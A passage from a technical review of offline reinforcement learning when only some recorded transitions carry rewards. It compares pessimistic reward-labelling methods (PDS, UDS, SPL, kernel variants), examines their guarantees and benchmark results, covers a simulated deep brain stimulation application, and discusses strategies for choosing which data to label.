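Nearly all of PDS's lead over plain prediction comes from the drawer-opening task; the two methods were nearly equal on the other three tasks. On drawer opening, the spread across the five runs was 40 points for plain prediction and 0.4 for PDS, so the penalty seems to have made training more reliable.

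The average ranking of UDS and plain prediction is the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found on the same four tasks. The ranking is the same in both studies for closing the door but differs for opening the door and the drawer, so the choice between zeros and predictions depends on more than the labels. CDS+UDS had the highest average in the earlier study, but Hu and colleagues did not include it in this experiment.

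The maze experiment did include it. In that experiment, a four-legged robot has to reach one of three goals, and the reward is 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. The random split assigns each trajectory to a randomly chosen goal, while the directed split assigns it to the goal nearest its endpoint. Only trajectories assigned to the target goal keep their rewards. "Play" and "diverse" are two D4RL collections of recordings in the same maze.

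| Recordings | Split | UDS | Plain prediction | CDS+UDS | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Directed | 15.8 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Play | Random | 19.6 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Diverse | Directed | 8.7 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Diverse | Random | 9.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 42.5 |

CDS+UDS beat PDS by 8 points on the randomly split play data and matched it on the directed play data. PDS had a clear lead only on the directed diverse data.

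This experiment provides the best evidence for the penalty, because both splits use the same recordings and differ only in which of them have labels. A penalty for unfamiliar cases should help more when the labelled and unlabelled data differ. PDS beat plain prediction by 13.8 and 33.0 points with the directed split, where the two sets differ, but by only 2.0 and 0.3 points with the random split, where they have the same distribution.

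The low scores of UDS are harder to explain. In the directed split, few unlabelled trajectories end near the target goal, so most of the zero labels are probably correct. UDS still scored only 8.7 on the diverse data, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause. Hu and colleagues also mention tests in a kitchen simulation and a larger maze, but report no scores for either in their tables.

### Whether a better reward model would do as well

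Plain prediction may have lost only because its reward model was poor. To check this, Hu and colleagues tried four network sizes, one to three passes through the training data, and an ensemble of ten networks without a penalty. They used the four tests that mix expert and random data. The table gives the best score from each set of changes and both scores they report for PDS.

| Test (labelled / unlabelled) | Best network size | Best training length | Ten networks, no penalty | PDS, main results | PDS, appendix |
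|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert / random | 13.3 | 39.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 77.6 |
| Walker, random / expert | 99.4 | 101.2 | 91.4 | 101.4 | 105.1 |
| Hopper, expert / random | 36.6 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 61.5 |
| Hopper, random / expert | 92.3 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 92.3 | 93.8 |

The ten-network ensemble is the most useful comparison because PDS also has ten networks. PDS scored higher in all four tests, whichever of its scores one uses, though on the hopper with expert labels its lead in the main results is within the reported spread. The penalty therefore adds something beyond averaging several models. But these tests can't show that disagreement is the right thing to penalise, because they don't compare PDS with an ensemble that lowers every unlabelled reward by the same amount.

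The claim that PDS beats a well-tuned reward model depends on which PDS scores are right. With the appendix scores and expert labels, PDS leads the best reward-model variant by 38 points on the walker and 22 on the hopper. With the main scores, the best variant matches PDS in three tests and comes within about 3 points in the fourth. The comparison favours plain prediction because it picks the best of several variants by their true scores, which an offline learner can't see. Two passes through the data were best for the walker but not for the hopper, for instance, whereas PDS used one setting throughout.

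Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two scores for the walker with expert labels, 39.5 and 77.6. Both are averages over five runs with the same amounts of data, and the runs spread by only 8 to 10 points. Plain prediction scored almost the same in both places, for example 27.9 and 27.8 on the hopper with expert labels, so some setting of PDS probably changed between the two experiments. The appendix describes the default PDS network as having two hidden layers in one place and three in another, but Hu and colleagues don't say whether this caused the difference. The preprint record lists only one version, from February 2023, and so contains no correction.

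They also varied k by hand on these tests and report that intermediate values gave a better compromise than either UDS or plain prediction. The learned state values varied most under plain prediction and least under UDS. Low variation doesn't indicate accuracy, though, since labels fixed at zero don't vary at all.

### Scores above those from true rewards

PDS matched or beat training with the true rewards in all ten hopper and walker tests. The largest gap was on the walker with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, where PDS scored 101.4 and training with the true rewards scored 15.8. The penalty can't account for much of that gap, because plain prediction without the penalty scored 95.3.

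No learned reward is more accurate than the true one, so better labels can't be the reason. The score for true rewards also looks low. Yu and colleagues got 71.9 from true rewards in a smaller hopper test, with 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions and 10,000 labelled random ones. Hu and colleagues got 40.1 with 100,000 expert and 50,000 random transitions, even though two thirds of their data was expert rather than half. The algorithm or its settings probably handled this mixture badly.

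Errors in the predicted rewards may then have compensated for the problem. A network trained only on random stumbling has to extrapolate to predict the reward for expert walking. If its predictions are too high, the values of expert actions rise, and IQL's exponential weights make the policy imitate them more strongly. Hu and colleagues don't test this explanation or report how accurate the predicted rewards were.

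A policy that copied the expert well would also score about 100, and the 100,000 unlabelled expert transitions might be enough to train one without any reward. The tables include no imitation method, so they don't rule this out.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on how much the reward matters, using five algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL and 15 robot-arm tasks. In each case the researchers replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the robot stayed upright under IQL. "Mixed" data come from many policies.

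| Data | Recorded behaviour | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 571 | 539 | 595 | 631 |
| Hopper, mixed | 197 | 599 | 223 | 22 | 88 |
| Hopper, expert | 973 | 993 | 608 | 659 | 440 |
| Walker, medium | 840 | 930 | 831 | 977 | 739 |
| Walker, mixed | 276 | 660 | 314 | 211 | 120 |
| Walker, expert | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 955 | 1,000 |

On the medium hopper data, IQL kept the robot upright longer with negated rewards than with true ones. Staying upright is only part of the task, but the score on these data is almost proportional to episode length. On the mixed data, wrong rewards led to far worse results than true ones.

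The explanation combines a property of the algorithms with a property of the data. Suppose staff stop recording whenever the parcel robot jams. The long recordings are then the ones without jams. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything outside the data, so it prefers movements after which the recording continues, almost regardless of the reward. The paper calls this preference a survival instinct. It proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

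maximise V_r̃^π subject to E_π[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0

where r̃ is now any reward attached to the data, and c is 1 for a state and action that the data distribution never produces and 0 otherwise. If every policy that nearly solves this problem is also nearly optimal for the true reward, the wrong reward does little harm. Data from an optimal policy satisfy this condition, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. The proof doesn't cover IQL, but the experiments suggest that IQL is sometimes pessimistic enough to behave in the same way.

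Two details of the experiments make wrong rewards look somewhat better than they are. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings separately for each dataset and type of reward, using scores from the simulator, so the true reward still influenced the results. When they trained with wrong rewards, they also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. On random hopper data, the ATAC algorithm scored 5.6 with true rewards and 30.5 with negated ones. It scored 18.8 with true rewards when the falls were removed, so about half of the gain came from removing the falls.

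Shin and colleagues found the same problem when looking for benchmarks to test learned rewards. On many D4RL tasks, replacing every reward with zero or another constant gave policies about as good as the true rewards did, or better. They warn that a high score on these tasks need not mean a better learned reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of their study, shows that one algorithm becomes plain imitation when all rewards are zero. IQL's policy step has the same form. If every reward is zero, Q and V are both zero, so every recorded action gets the same weight, exp(0) = 1.

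This weakens the evidence from the six PDS tests that use only medium data. Lower rewards can change how closely IQL imitates the data, so a lead of about 9 points on the hopper doesn't show that the penalised rewards were better. The reward clearly matters in the tests with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, since zero rewards reduced the walker's score to 0.4. But those tests may require only a rough ranking that puts expert movements above random ones, which plain reward prediction already provides.

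The maze and the door and drawer tasks are better tests of a learned reward, because Shin and colleagues found in both versions of their study that rewards matter when the data are varied or come from several tasks. Some of these tasks are still uninformative. In the wrong-reward experiments, CQL closed the drawer in 91% of attempts with true rewards and 97% with negated ones, but its success at opening the door fell from 82% to zero. Every method in Hu and colleagues' table also scored about the same on closing the drawer.

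*Survival Instinct* recommends training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, and it turns the results into a measure of how much the data help on their own:

estimated data bias = J⋆ / ( J⋆ − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated) )

J⋆ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns after training on each wrong reward. If J⋆ is 100 and the worst of the three returns is 80, the measure is 5. If the worst is 20, it is 1.25. The measure is infinite when even the worst wrong reward leads to an optimal policy, so a reward model can't show any benefit on such data. Hu and colleagues didn't run a control with wrong rewards for PDS. UDS comes closest, but it keeps the true rewards on the labelled data.

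## Guarantees without a linear model, and a medical application (2024 to 2025)

The PDS guarantee requires the reward and the dynamics to be linear in a known list of features. Suppose the parcel robot drops parcels when it grips too weakly and crushes them when it grips too hard. A reward that is linear in grip force can't peak in the middle. An engineer could add the square of the force as a feature, but would have to know in advance that it matters. Adding every possible product of the measurements makes the list grow quickly. Twenty measurements give 21 features up to degree one (counting a constant), 231 up to degree two and 1,771 up to degree three. The dynamics term of the PDS bound grows with d^{3/2}, where d is the number of features, so going from degree one to degree three makes it more than 700 times larger.

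### Similarity in place of features

Lai and colleagues, who published their method in a journal in 2025, avoid writing down features at all. They use a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two state-action pairs z and z′ are. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp( −|z − z′|² / (2l²) )

which is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale l sets how quickly it falls. This kernel equals the inner product φ(z)ᵀφ(z′) for a feature vector with infinitely many entries. Ridge regression needs only the inner products, so the learner can use all these features without computing any of them.

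The penalised reward then becomes

r̃(z) = max( kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹y − (β/√ν) · √( k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k ), 0 )

where y lists the scores, k lists the similarities between z and each scored movement, and K holds the similarities among the scored movements. With a finite list of features, this is the same penalised reward as in PDS.

Suppose a person has scored 100 recordings of one movement and nothing else. Leaving out the multiplier β, the uncertainty is 0.10 for that movement, 0.44 for a movement whose similarity to it is 0.9, and 1.00 for one whose similarity is 0. Scoring more recordings of the first movement would hardly reduce the uncertainty for the second, which can't fall below √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

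The method assumes that the reward is smooth, rather than linear in a short list of features. The true reward must have a bounded norm in the kernel's space of functions, which roughly means that similar movements earn similar rewards. If the length scale l is too long, the kernel treats different movements as similar and the penalty is too small.

### Eigenvalue decay and the kernel bound

A kernel with infinitely many features can still be learnable if only a few of them matter much. Its eigenvalues σ₁, σ₂, … measure how much each independent direction in feature space contributes to the similarities. The faster they fall, the fewer directions the learner has to estimate. Lai and colleagues measure this by the maximum information gain G(N), the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/λ) for any dataset of N points. G(N) plays the role of the number of features in a linear model. Below, m is the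 number of measurements in z, and d describes the spectrum in each case.

| Condition | Eigenvalues | Growth of G(N) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite spectrum | σⱼ = 0 for j > d | d log N | d ordinary features |
| Exponential decay | σⱼ ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂ jᵈ) | (log N)^{1 + 1/d} | squared exponential kernel |
| Polynomial decay | σⱼ ≤ C₁ j^{−d} | N^{(m+1)/(d+m)} log N | Matérn kernel, for rougher functions |

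The multiplier β grows like √G(N), while the uncertainty of a well-covered movement shrinks like 1/√N. With polynomial decay, the growth and the shrinkage nearly cancel. For d = 2 and nine measurements, ten times as many scores would lower the product of β and the uncertainty by only about 10%, ignoring logarithms.

The main theorem covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of labelled and unlabelled episodes, and N their total. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

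suboptimality ≤ 2β Σₕ E_π⋆[ √(φᵀΛ₀,ₕ⁻¹φ) ] + 2B Σₕ E_π⋆[ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) ]

Λ₀,ₕ sums over the labelled data at step h, and Λₕ over a share of all the data. For a finite spectrum, the multipliers are

β = S·√(1 + 1/N₀) + √( C₁ d log N₀ + log(1/δ²) )  and  B = C₂ H √( d log(N/δ) )

where S bounds the norm of the true reward. As in PDS, one sum is for the reward and one for the dynamics, and both follow the path of the optimal policy.

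The dynamics sum uses only a share of the data because Lai and colleagues split the episodes into H equal parts and use a different part for each step. This keeps the estimated value of the next state independent of the data in the current regression. Under a further assumption about coverage, and with 1/(1 − γ) in PDS read as H, the rates compare as follows:

- PDS with linear features: H√(d/N₀) + H²d/√N₁
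- finite-spectrum kernel with splitting: H√(d/N₀) + H^{5/2}√(d/N₁)

Splitting multiplies the dynamics term by √(H/d), so it helps only when the number of features, d, exceeds the number of steps, H. When H = 100, the term becomes about three times larger with 10 features and about three times smaller with 1,000.

These rates depend on a strong assumption that the data cover every direction in feature space by at least c_min, including directions that the optimal policy never uses. The rates also omit a factor of 1/√c_min, which is at least √d because the features have length at most 1. No positive c_min is possible with infinitely many directions, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge, so they have no proven rate for the squared exponential kernel, although the bound with the two sums still applies to it.

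Their proof repeats the step that fails in the proof for PDS. The short argument for pointwise penalties repairs it here too, as long as r̃ is again left out of the regression. The regression should also leave out the labelled episodes, because each penalised reward depends on all of them, which breaks the independence that splitting is meant to provide.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In an artificial eight-step task, the value of the learned policy closely followed c₀ − c₁/√N₀ − c₂/√N₁, the form they expected for exponential decay. They fitted all three constants to the same results, so the match is only weak support for the rate. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they compared the squared exponential kernel with linear, quadratic and cubic features. The kernel generally did better with up to 500 unlabelled episodes, most clearly with 100 or fewer.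 They didn't compare the method with setting the missing rewards to zero or with plain reward prediction.

### Penalising only the reward

The kernel method still needs a penalty for the dynamics, which is hard to set because each value estimate depends on the previous one. The learner must therefore bound the error of a quantity that changes with every update. If the algorithm makes K updates and each bound may fail with probability α, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as Kα. Dividing α by K keeps this chance to at most α but makes every penalty larger.

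*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) omits this penalty. Its method, semi-pessimistic pseudo-labelling (SPL), computes a lower estimate r̃ of the reward, attaches it to every transition, and runs an ordinary algorithm with no further penalty. One version uses fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. The other learns a model of the dynamics and trains the policy partly on simulated steps.

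Grip B shows why removing the penalty for the dynamics can work. It had thousands of recordings but only two scores, so nearly all the uncertainty was about the reward, and removing the penalty would change almost nothing. It may even help, because the theoretical multiplier for the dynamics can be far too large.

### Semi-coverage and pointwise confidence

Zhu and colleagues need two conditions in place of the linear model. They call the first semi-coverage:

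- the labelled data cover the optimal policy, so the ratio C⋆ is finite for the labelled data;
- the labelled and unlabelled data together cover every policy, so the largest ratio C^π over all policies π is finite for the pooled data.

C⋆_L and C_all denote these two numbers. The parcel robot would meet the condition if a skilled operator produced the 500 scored movements and the unscored recordings came from an arm trying every kind of movement. More unlabelled data help if they include new kinds of movement. Another million recordings from an operator who never throws parcels would still leave throwing uncovered.

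The second condition is that, for each state and action separately, r̃(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) with probability at least 1 − α. PDS uses a stronger, uniform guarantee that r̃ ≤ r for all states and actions at once. With 1,000 independently scored movements and α = 0.05, the pointwise condition allows r̃ to be too high for about 50 of them. For a 95% chance that none is too high, each can fail with a probability of only about 0.00005. If errors are normal, this raises the penalty from 1.64 to 3.89 standard errors.

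The FQI version also requires completeness, meaning that an exact update of any candidate Q-function, with any candidate reward, gives another candidate Q-function. Completeness is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP, but it is also hard to check for a neural network.

### The regret bound

For the version that models the dynamics, Zhu and colleagues bound the regret, which here means the average suboptimality over possible datasets:

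regret ≤ 2α·r_max/(1 − γ)² + c·√C⋆_L·‖r − r̃‖_L/(1 − γ)² + c·γV_max·√C_all·‖P − P̂‖/(1 − γ)²

Here V_max = r_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value. ‖r − r̃‖_L is the root mean square gap between the true and penalised rewards over the labelled data, and ‖P − P̂‖ is the corresponding error in the dynamics over all the data. The three terms of the bound account for overestimated rewards, the size of the reward penalty and errors in the dynamics. The bound for FQI has a regression error in place of the last term and an extra term that vanishes as the number of updates grows.

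With finitely many states and actions, the error in the dynamics shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the total number of transitions. The pooled data cover every policy, including the learned one, which may favour actions whose outcomes look too good by chance. The dynamics error under this policy therefore can't be much larger than the average error over the data, and it vanishes with unlimited unlabelled data. For small α, only the reward term is then left, and for that term the labels need to cover only the optimal policy.

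The first term is wrong as stated. The proof treats the learned policy as independent of the errors in r̃, but the algorithm uses r̃ to choose the policy. Suppose the robot makes a single decision. One movement is worth 0.6, and its penalised reward is correct. Another 100 movements are worth nothing, and each independently has a 5% chance of a penalised reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0. This meets the pointwise condition with α = 0.05. In 99.4% of datasets, at least one worthless movement gets a reward of 1 and the learner picks such a movement, so the regret is about 0.60. If the worthless movements make up 1% of the labelled data and the dynamics are known, the bound is only about 0.12.

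This is the selection effect that makes pessimism necessary in the first place. The remedy is the uniform condition that Zhu and colleagues hoped to avoid. With it, a shorter argument works when the dynamics are known:

V_r^π⋆ − V_r^π̂ ≤ V_r^π⋆ − V_r̃^π̂ ≤ V_r^π⋆ − V_r̃^π⋆ ≤ √C⋆_L·‖r − r̃‖_L/(1 − γ)

The first step holds because r̃ is never above r, and the second because π̂ is the best policy for r̃. The result also has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the published reward term, which makes it 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99, even before counting c. In the published proof, c includes a factor of 1/√ρ_min that the shorter argument doesn't need. Here ρ_min is the lowest probability of any starting state in a reference distribution, so with 10,000 states this factor is at least 100.

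Their main conclusion therefore still holds when there are finitely many states and actions, since it already assumes that α is very small. Choosing α small enough to cover all states and actions at once increases the reward penalty, but only by a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm.

### Using unscored movements to shrink the reward penalty

In PDS the reward penalty depends only on the scored movements. Zhu and colleagues also use the unscored ones, in four steps.

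1. Fit a flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to the scores.
2. On the labelled data, fit a linear regression to the differences between the scores and the forest's predictions.
3. On the unlabelled data, fit a linear regression with the same features to the forest's predictions.
4. Add the two regressions, and subtract a multiple of their combined standard error.

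The simplest regression has only a constant, so it estimates the average reward. With 500 scores whose standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error is 0.013. If the forest explains three quarters of the variance on new movements, the differences in step 2 have a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging the forest's predictions over 49,500 unscored movements adds little error, so the combined standard error is about 0.007.

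The gain comes from the part of the reward that the linear features miss. In this example, the estimate of the average becomes twice as precise, but the rewards of individual movements still differ from that average by about 0.26. A penalty of two standard errors, or 0.014, is far too small to keep r̃ below the true reward of each movement. If the linear model were exactly right, it would be safe to use, but the forest would bring no gain.

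The method also assumes that the two datasets have the same distribution, but semi-coverage is most useful when they don't. Suppose the true reward for every movement is 0.6. The labelled data contain 1,000 scores of grip A, averaging 0.6, and two scores of grip B that happen to average 0.9. All the unscored recordings use grip B. A forest that reproduces these averages leaves almost no error for step 2, and step 3 returns 0.9, so the method gives every movement a reward near 0.9 with a tiny penalty. A regression on the scores alone would have given 0.6. Using the same scores to fit the forest and measure its errors makes the problem worse, because the errors will usually look too small.

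### When the recordings miss some policies

Without full coverage of the pooled data, C_all is infinite and the bound fails. Suppose no recording shows the arm throwing a parcel, and the learned model predicts that a thrown parcel lands in its bin, a state worth 50. In reality it lands on the floor, a state worth 0. The reward penalty can lower the reward for the throw itself from at most 1 to 0, but it doesn't reduce the predicted value of 50 for the state that follows, so the robot learns to throw.

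Zhu and colleagues propose a second penalty for such cases:

r̃_PPL(s, a) = r̃(s, a) − z · γV_max · Σ_s′ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|

where z is the same multiple as in the reward penalty. They call this pessimistic pseudo-labelling (PPL). Its bound replaces C_all with the coverage of the optimal policy by the pooled data, so it no longer matters whether the recordings include throws. The true P is unknown, however, so the learner has to estimate the size of the error, which is the task SPL was designed to avoid. The penalty is also severe. If P̂ moves one percentage point of probability from one state to another, the sum is 0.02. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100 and z = 2, the penalty is then about 4, four times the largest reward.

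In the simulations, SPL did better when the unlabelled data came from a nearly random policy, and PPL did better when it came from a nearly optimal one.

### Grid, synthetic and locomotion tests

In the first experiment, a robot on a 3 × 3 grid has two steps to reach a corner, where the reward averages 10. Other moves average −0.1 with large random variation. The 120 labelled transitions come from a policy that is mostly optimal, and the unlabelled ones from random exploration. Over 20 repetitions, SPL earned more than plain prediction. A version given the true dynamics earned slightly more than SPL, but adding unlabelled data soon eliminated its lead, as the theory predicts. When the labelled data were closer to random, plain prediction earned nearly as much as SPL.

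The penalty in this experiment differs from the one in the theory, though. It is about twice the standard deviation of the scores for a movement, not divided by the square root of their number, so it doesn't shrink as scores accumulate. A movement with a single score gets no penalty.

The second experiment has two-dimensional states, three actions and rewards averaging 5a(s₁ + s₂), where the action a is −1, 0 or 1. In one setting, the labelled data come from random actions. In the other, Zhu and colleagues removed 80% of the labelled transitions with suboptimal actions. They compared six methods over 100 repetitions, all using FQI. SPL and PDS generally had the lowest regret, and SPL did better than PDS as labelled or unlabelled data increased. Plain prediction and training on labelled data alone did worse. The regret of UDS rose as unlabelled data were added.

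SPL had extra help here from a step that discarded the unlabelled transitions with the most uncertain rewards, keeping 90% in the first setting and only 30% in the second. Discarding data is another form of caution, but it can remove the full coverage that the theory requires. The researchers set the two percentages according to how the labelled data had been produced, which a real user may not know.

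The third experiment uses the hopper, walker and half-cheetah robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each robot has 10,000 labelled expert transitions, plus unlabelled recordings from the training of an expert or medium policy. SPL scored highest in most cases, ahead of plain prediction, UDS and training on labelled data alone. The number of repetitions is 100 in the main text but five in the appendix. The version of SPL used here simulates at most five steps from a recorded state before starting again, which limits how far errors in the dynamics can build up even without a penalty.

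Zhu and colleagues leave PDS out of this comparison because, they say, its practical version is built on FQI. However, Hu and colleagues ran PDS with implicit Q-learning on the hopper and the walker, and its penalised rewards can be combined with other offline algorithms. Of the three experiments, only the small synthetic task compares SPL with PDS.

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

The method was motivated by deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses deep into the brain. The pulses reduce tremor, stiffness and slowness of movement. A physician usually sets their strength, which then stays constant. Adaptive stimulation adjusts the strength to the patient's brain signals and symptoms.

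Zhu and colleagues used data from one volunteer at the University of California, San Francisco. The volunteer's implant recorded brain signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrived only every 120 seconds. The state consists of five measures of signal power, and the action is a current of either 2.3 or 3.1 milliamps. The reward is minus the logarithm of the slowness score, so less slowness gives a higher reward.

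They trained on simulated data rather than directly on the patient's record. To generate the data, they fitted a random forest to the rewards and a transformer (a type of neural network for sequences) to the changes in brain signals. The simulation set the current at random every ten minutes for five hours and twenty minutes. This gave 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. All methods used FQI, and the table shows averages over 200 simulated datasets.

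| Method | Unlabelled data | Penalty | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | yes | lowest reward for all unlabelled data | −1,205 |
| Labelled data only | no | none | −1,198 |
| Labelled data only, penalised | no | reward | −1,179 |
| Plain prediction | yes | none | −1,166 |
| PDS | yes | reward and value | −1,142 |
| SPL | yes | reward | −1,124 |

SPL scored 74 points higher than training on labelled data alone and 18 points higher than PDS. The standard errors are at most 2.3, so random variation in the simulations doesn't explain these gaps. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lead over PDS to leaving out the unnecessary penalty on values. But SPL also has a tighter reward penalty, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

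It is surprising that UDS came last, because it should do well when both currents have the same share of labelled observations, and here one observation in 120 has a score regardless of the current. But UDS shrinks the difference in reward between the two currents to less than 1% of its true size here, so small chance differences in the labelled share can easily outweigh that difference.

No patient received the learned policy. Zhu and colleagues report simulated rewards, so an error in the fitted models could make a policy look better than it is. The standard errors measure only variation between simulations of the same patient, so they don't show whether the results would hold for other patients. The comparison also leaves out the physician's setting and constant stimulation, so it doesn't show whether SPL would improve on current treatment. Because the reward is a logarithm summed over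 time, a gain of 18 points doesn't translate directly into a change in symptoms.

The simulated data suit SPL because random choices cover both currents well, but they cover rapid switching much less well. The current could change only every ten minutes, giving about 16 changes in the whole simulation, while an adaptive device might change it every few seconds.

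## Choosing which data to label (2025 to 2026)

Only labelled recordings can reduce uncertainty about the reward, and the number of labels is limited. If the person watching the parcel robot has time to score only 500 of the 50,000 movements, it matters which 500 they pick. The methods described so far take the labelled data as given, but two studies from the University of Massachusetts address how to choose which data to label.

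### Choosing states when everything else gets zero

In a 2026 journal paper, Chaudhari and colleagues start from a log without rewards and can label up to B states. Labelling a state gives the true reward of every recorded action in it. All other transitions get a reward of zero, as in UDS. Without a reward model, the labels for one state can't be used to estimate rewards in similar states.

Some of their selection rules need only the log:

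- Visitation sampling favours states that occur often in the log.
- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Guided sampling mixes visitation sampling with a preference for states that lead, in one step, to the state with the highest estimated value. This preference grows as labels accumulate.

In the "on-policy" variants, the frequencies come from the policy learned so far instead of the log.

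Other rules use an evaluator that gives the true return of any learned policy. Brute force tries every set of states to label. With 50 states and a budget of 25, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sets, which would take about 120,000 years to evaluate at 2,000 policies a minute. Greedy search adds one state at a time, choosing whichever raises the return most, and needs 950 evaluations in the same example. The table shows average returns when 30% of the states have labels.

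| Environment | Visitation | Visitation, on-policy | Guided | Uniform | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| Cliff walk | −463 | −93 | −370 | −1,275 | −84 |
| Two rooms | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Greedy search matched brute force in all six small environments, and the sets it found also worked on logs with a slightly different mix of expert and random actions. But the search needs the true return of every candidate policy, so to choose 500 of 50,000 movements, engineers would have to test about 25 million policies on the robot. Greedy search is therefore more useful as a benchmark for how much the simple rules could be improved.

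No simple rule did best everywhere. In the two-room environment, where the only reward is at a goal in the far room, uniform sampling did far better than the other rules. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to the other rules overlooking the rarely visited doorway between the rooms. However, the doorway's true reward is zero, so labelling it changes nothing when unlabelled states also get zero. Success depends instead on labelling a state from which the robot steps into the goal. If there were two such states and either was enough, uniform sampling would succeed in 51% of runs with 30% of the states labelled, and in 91% with 70%. The observed rates are 53% and 91%.

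The cliff walk has the opposite problem. Each step has a reward of -1 and a fall has a reward of -100, so zero is too high for every unlabelled state, and the learner walks off the cliff until the penalty is labelled. The on-policy rule probably does well because it labels the states that the current policy visits, including the dangerous ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues found three kinds of states in the best sets to label: states along the best routes, nearby states from which the agent can recover after a slip, and states with penalties. The penalty states probably need early labels because unlabelled states get a reward of zero, which hides the penalties. If unlabelled states got the lowest possible reward instead, the learner would tend to avoid the penalty states even without labels.

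In four larger video-game environments, fewer than 10% of the states have a non-zero reward. Labelling just those states would give the learner the same data as labelling everything, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are. In Breakout, guided sampling scored 7.1 with 15% of the states labelled and 17.4 with 45%, compared with about 17.8 with all of them labelled.

### What a label can change in the bound

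Zhang and colleagues keep the scores and fit a reward model to them, using the pointwise penalised reward from PDS. A score of zero is then informative too, because it lowers the predictions for similar movements. Their selection method is called successor-guided uncertainty reduction (SURE), and it starts from this bound:

suboptimality ≤ Γ_off + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √( E_{d⋆}[ σ(s, a)² ] )

Here σ(s, a) = √(φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ) is the reward uncertainty before multiplying by α, and Λ₀ sums over the labelled data. The distribution d⋆ is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on each state and action. Γ_off is the error from the dynamics and depends only on the recorded transitions. Choosing labels can therefore reduce only the second term, and a label helps most if it reduces uncertainty at the states and actions the optimal policy visits.

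The reward term is close to the one in the PDS bound, except that it uses the root mean square of the uncertainty along the optimal path instead of the average. The root mean square is never smaller than the average, but it is easier to minimise.

The published form of Γ_off has a flaw. It uses the largest dynamics uncertainty among the recorded transitions, on the grounds that pessimism keeps the learned policy close to the data. But the proof requires the best policy under the penalised reward to stay close to the data, and that policy can go anywhere. If no recording shows the robot's suction cup, Γ_off can shrink to zero even though the cup's effect on a parcel is still unknown to the learner. The two-sum bound for pointwise PDS avoids this problem because its dynamics term is evaluated along the optimal policy. Like Γ_off, that term doesn't depend on which data are labelled, so the reasoning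 behind SURE still holds.

### The value of one more label

Suppose for now that we know how often a good policy makes each movement, and call this reference distribution μ. The aim is to reduce the mean squared uncertainty under μ,

Φ = E_μ[ φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ ] = tr( ΣΛ₀⁻¹ )

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under μ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Scoring a movement with features φ changes Λ₀ to Λ₀ + φφᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

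(Λ₀ + φφᵀ)⁻¹ = Λ₀⁻¹ − Λ₀⁻¹φφᵀΛ₀⁻¹ / (1 + φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ)

Substituting this into Φ and subtracting gives the exact gain from the label:

gain = φᵀΛ₀⁻¹ΣΛ₀⁻¹φ / (1 + σ²)

The formula contains no scores, so the learner can compute the gain before asking the person. The multiplier α grows slightly with each label, but by the same amount for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The earlier log has 100 movements of type (1, 0) and 4 of type (0, 1). All of them are now scored, and ν = 1. If a good policy makes the first type of movement 90% of the time, another score for that type reduces Φ by 0.00009. Another score for the second type reduces it by 0.0033, 38 times as much, even though the policy makes that movement only 10% of the time.

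### Reachability times uncertainty

The learner doesn't know where the optimal policy goes, so SURE estimates it from the current policy. The estimate uses successor features, which are the discounted sum of the features that a policy will encounter after taking action a in state s:

ψ^π(s, a) = E_π[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Suppose gripping, carrying and placing each have their own feature, and the current policy does each once, in that order. With γ = 0.99, the successor features of gripping are (1, 0.99, 0.98). The last entry is 0.98 because placing comes two steps after gripping. For a movement that throws the parcel off the belt, that entry would be zero.

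After a first batch of randomly chosen labels, SURE repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

1. Fit the penalised reward to the scores, run the offline algorithm on all the data, and estimate the value of every recorded transition.
2. Take the transitions with the highest values as targets (32 or 64 of them in the larger tests).
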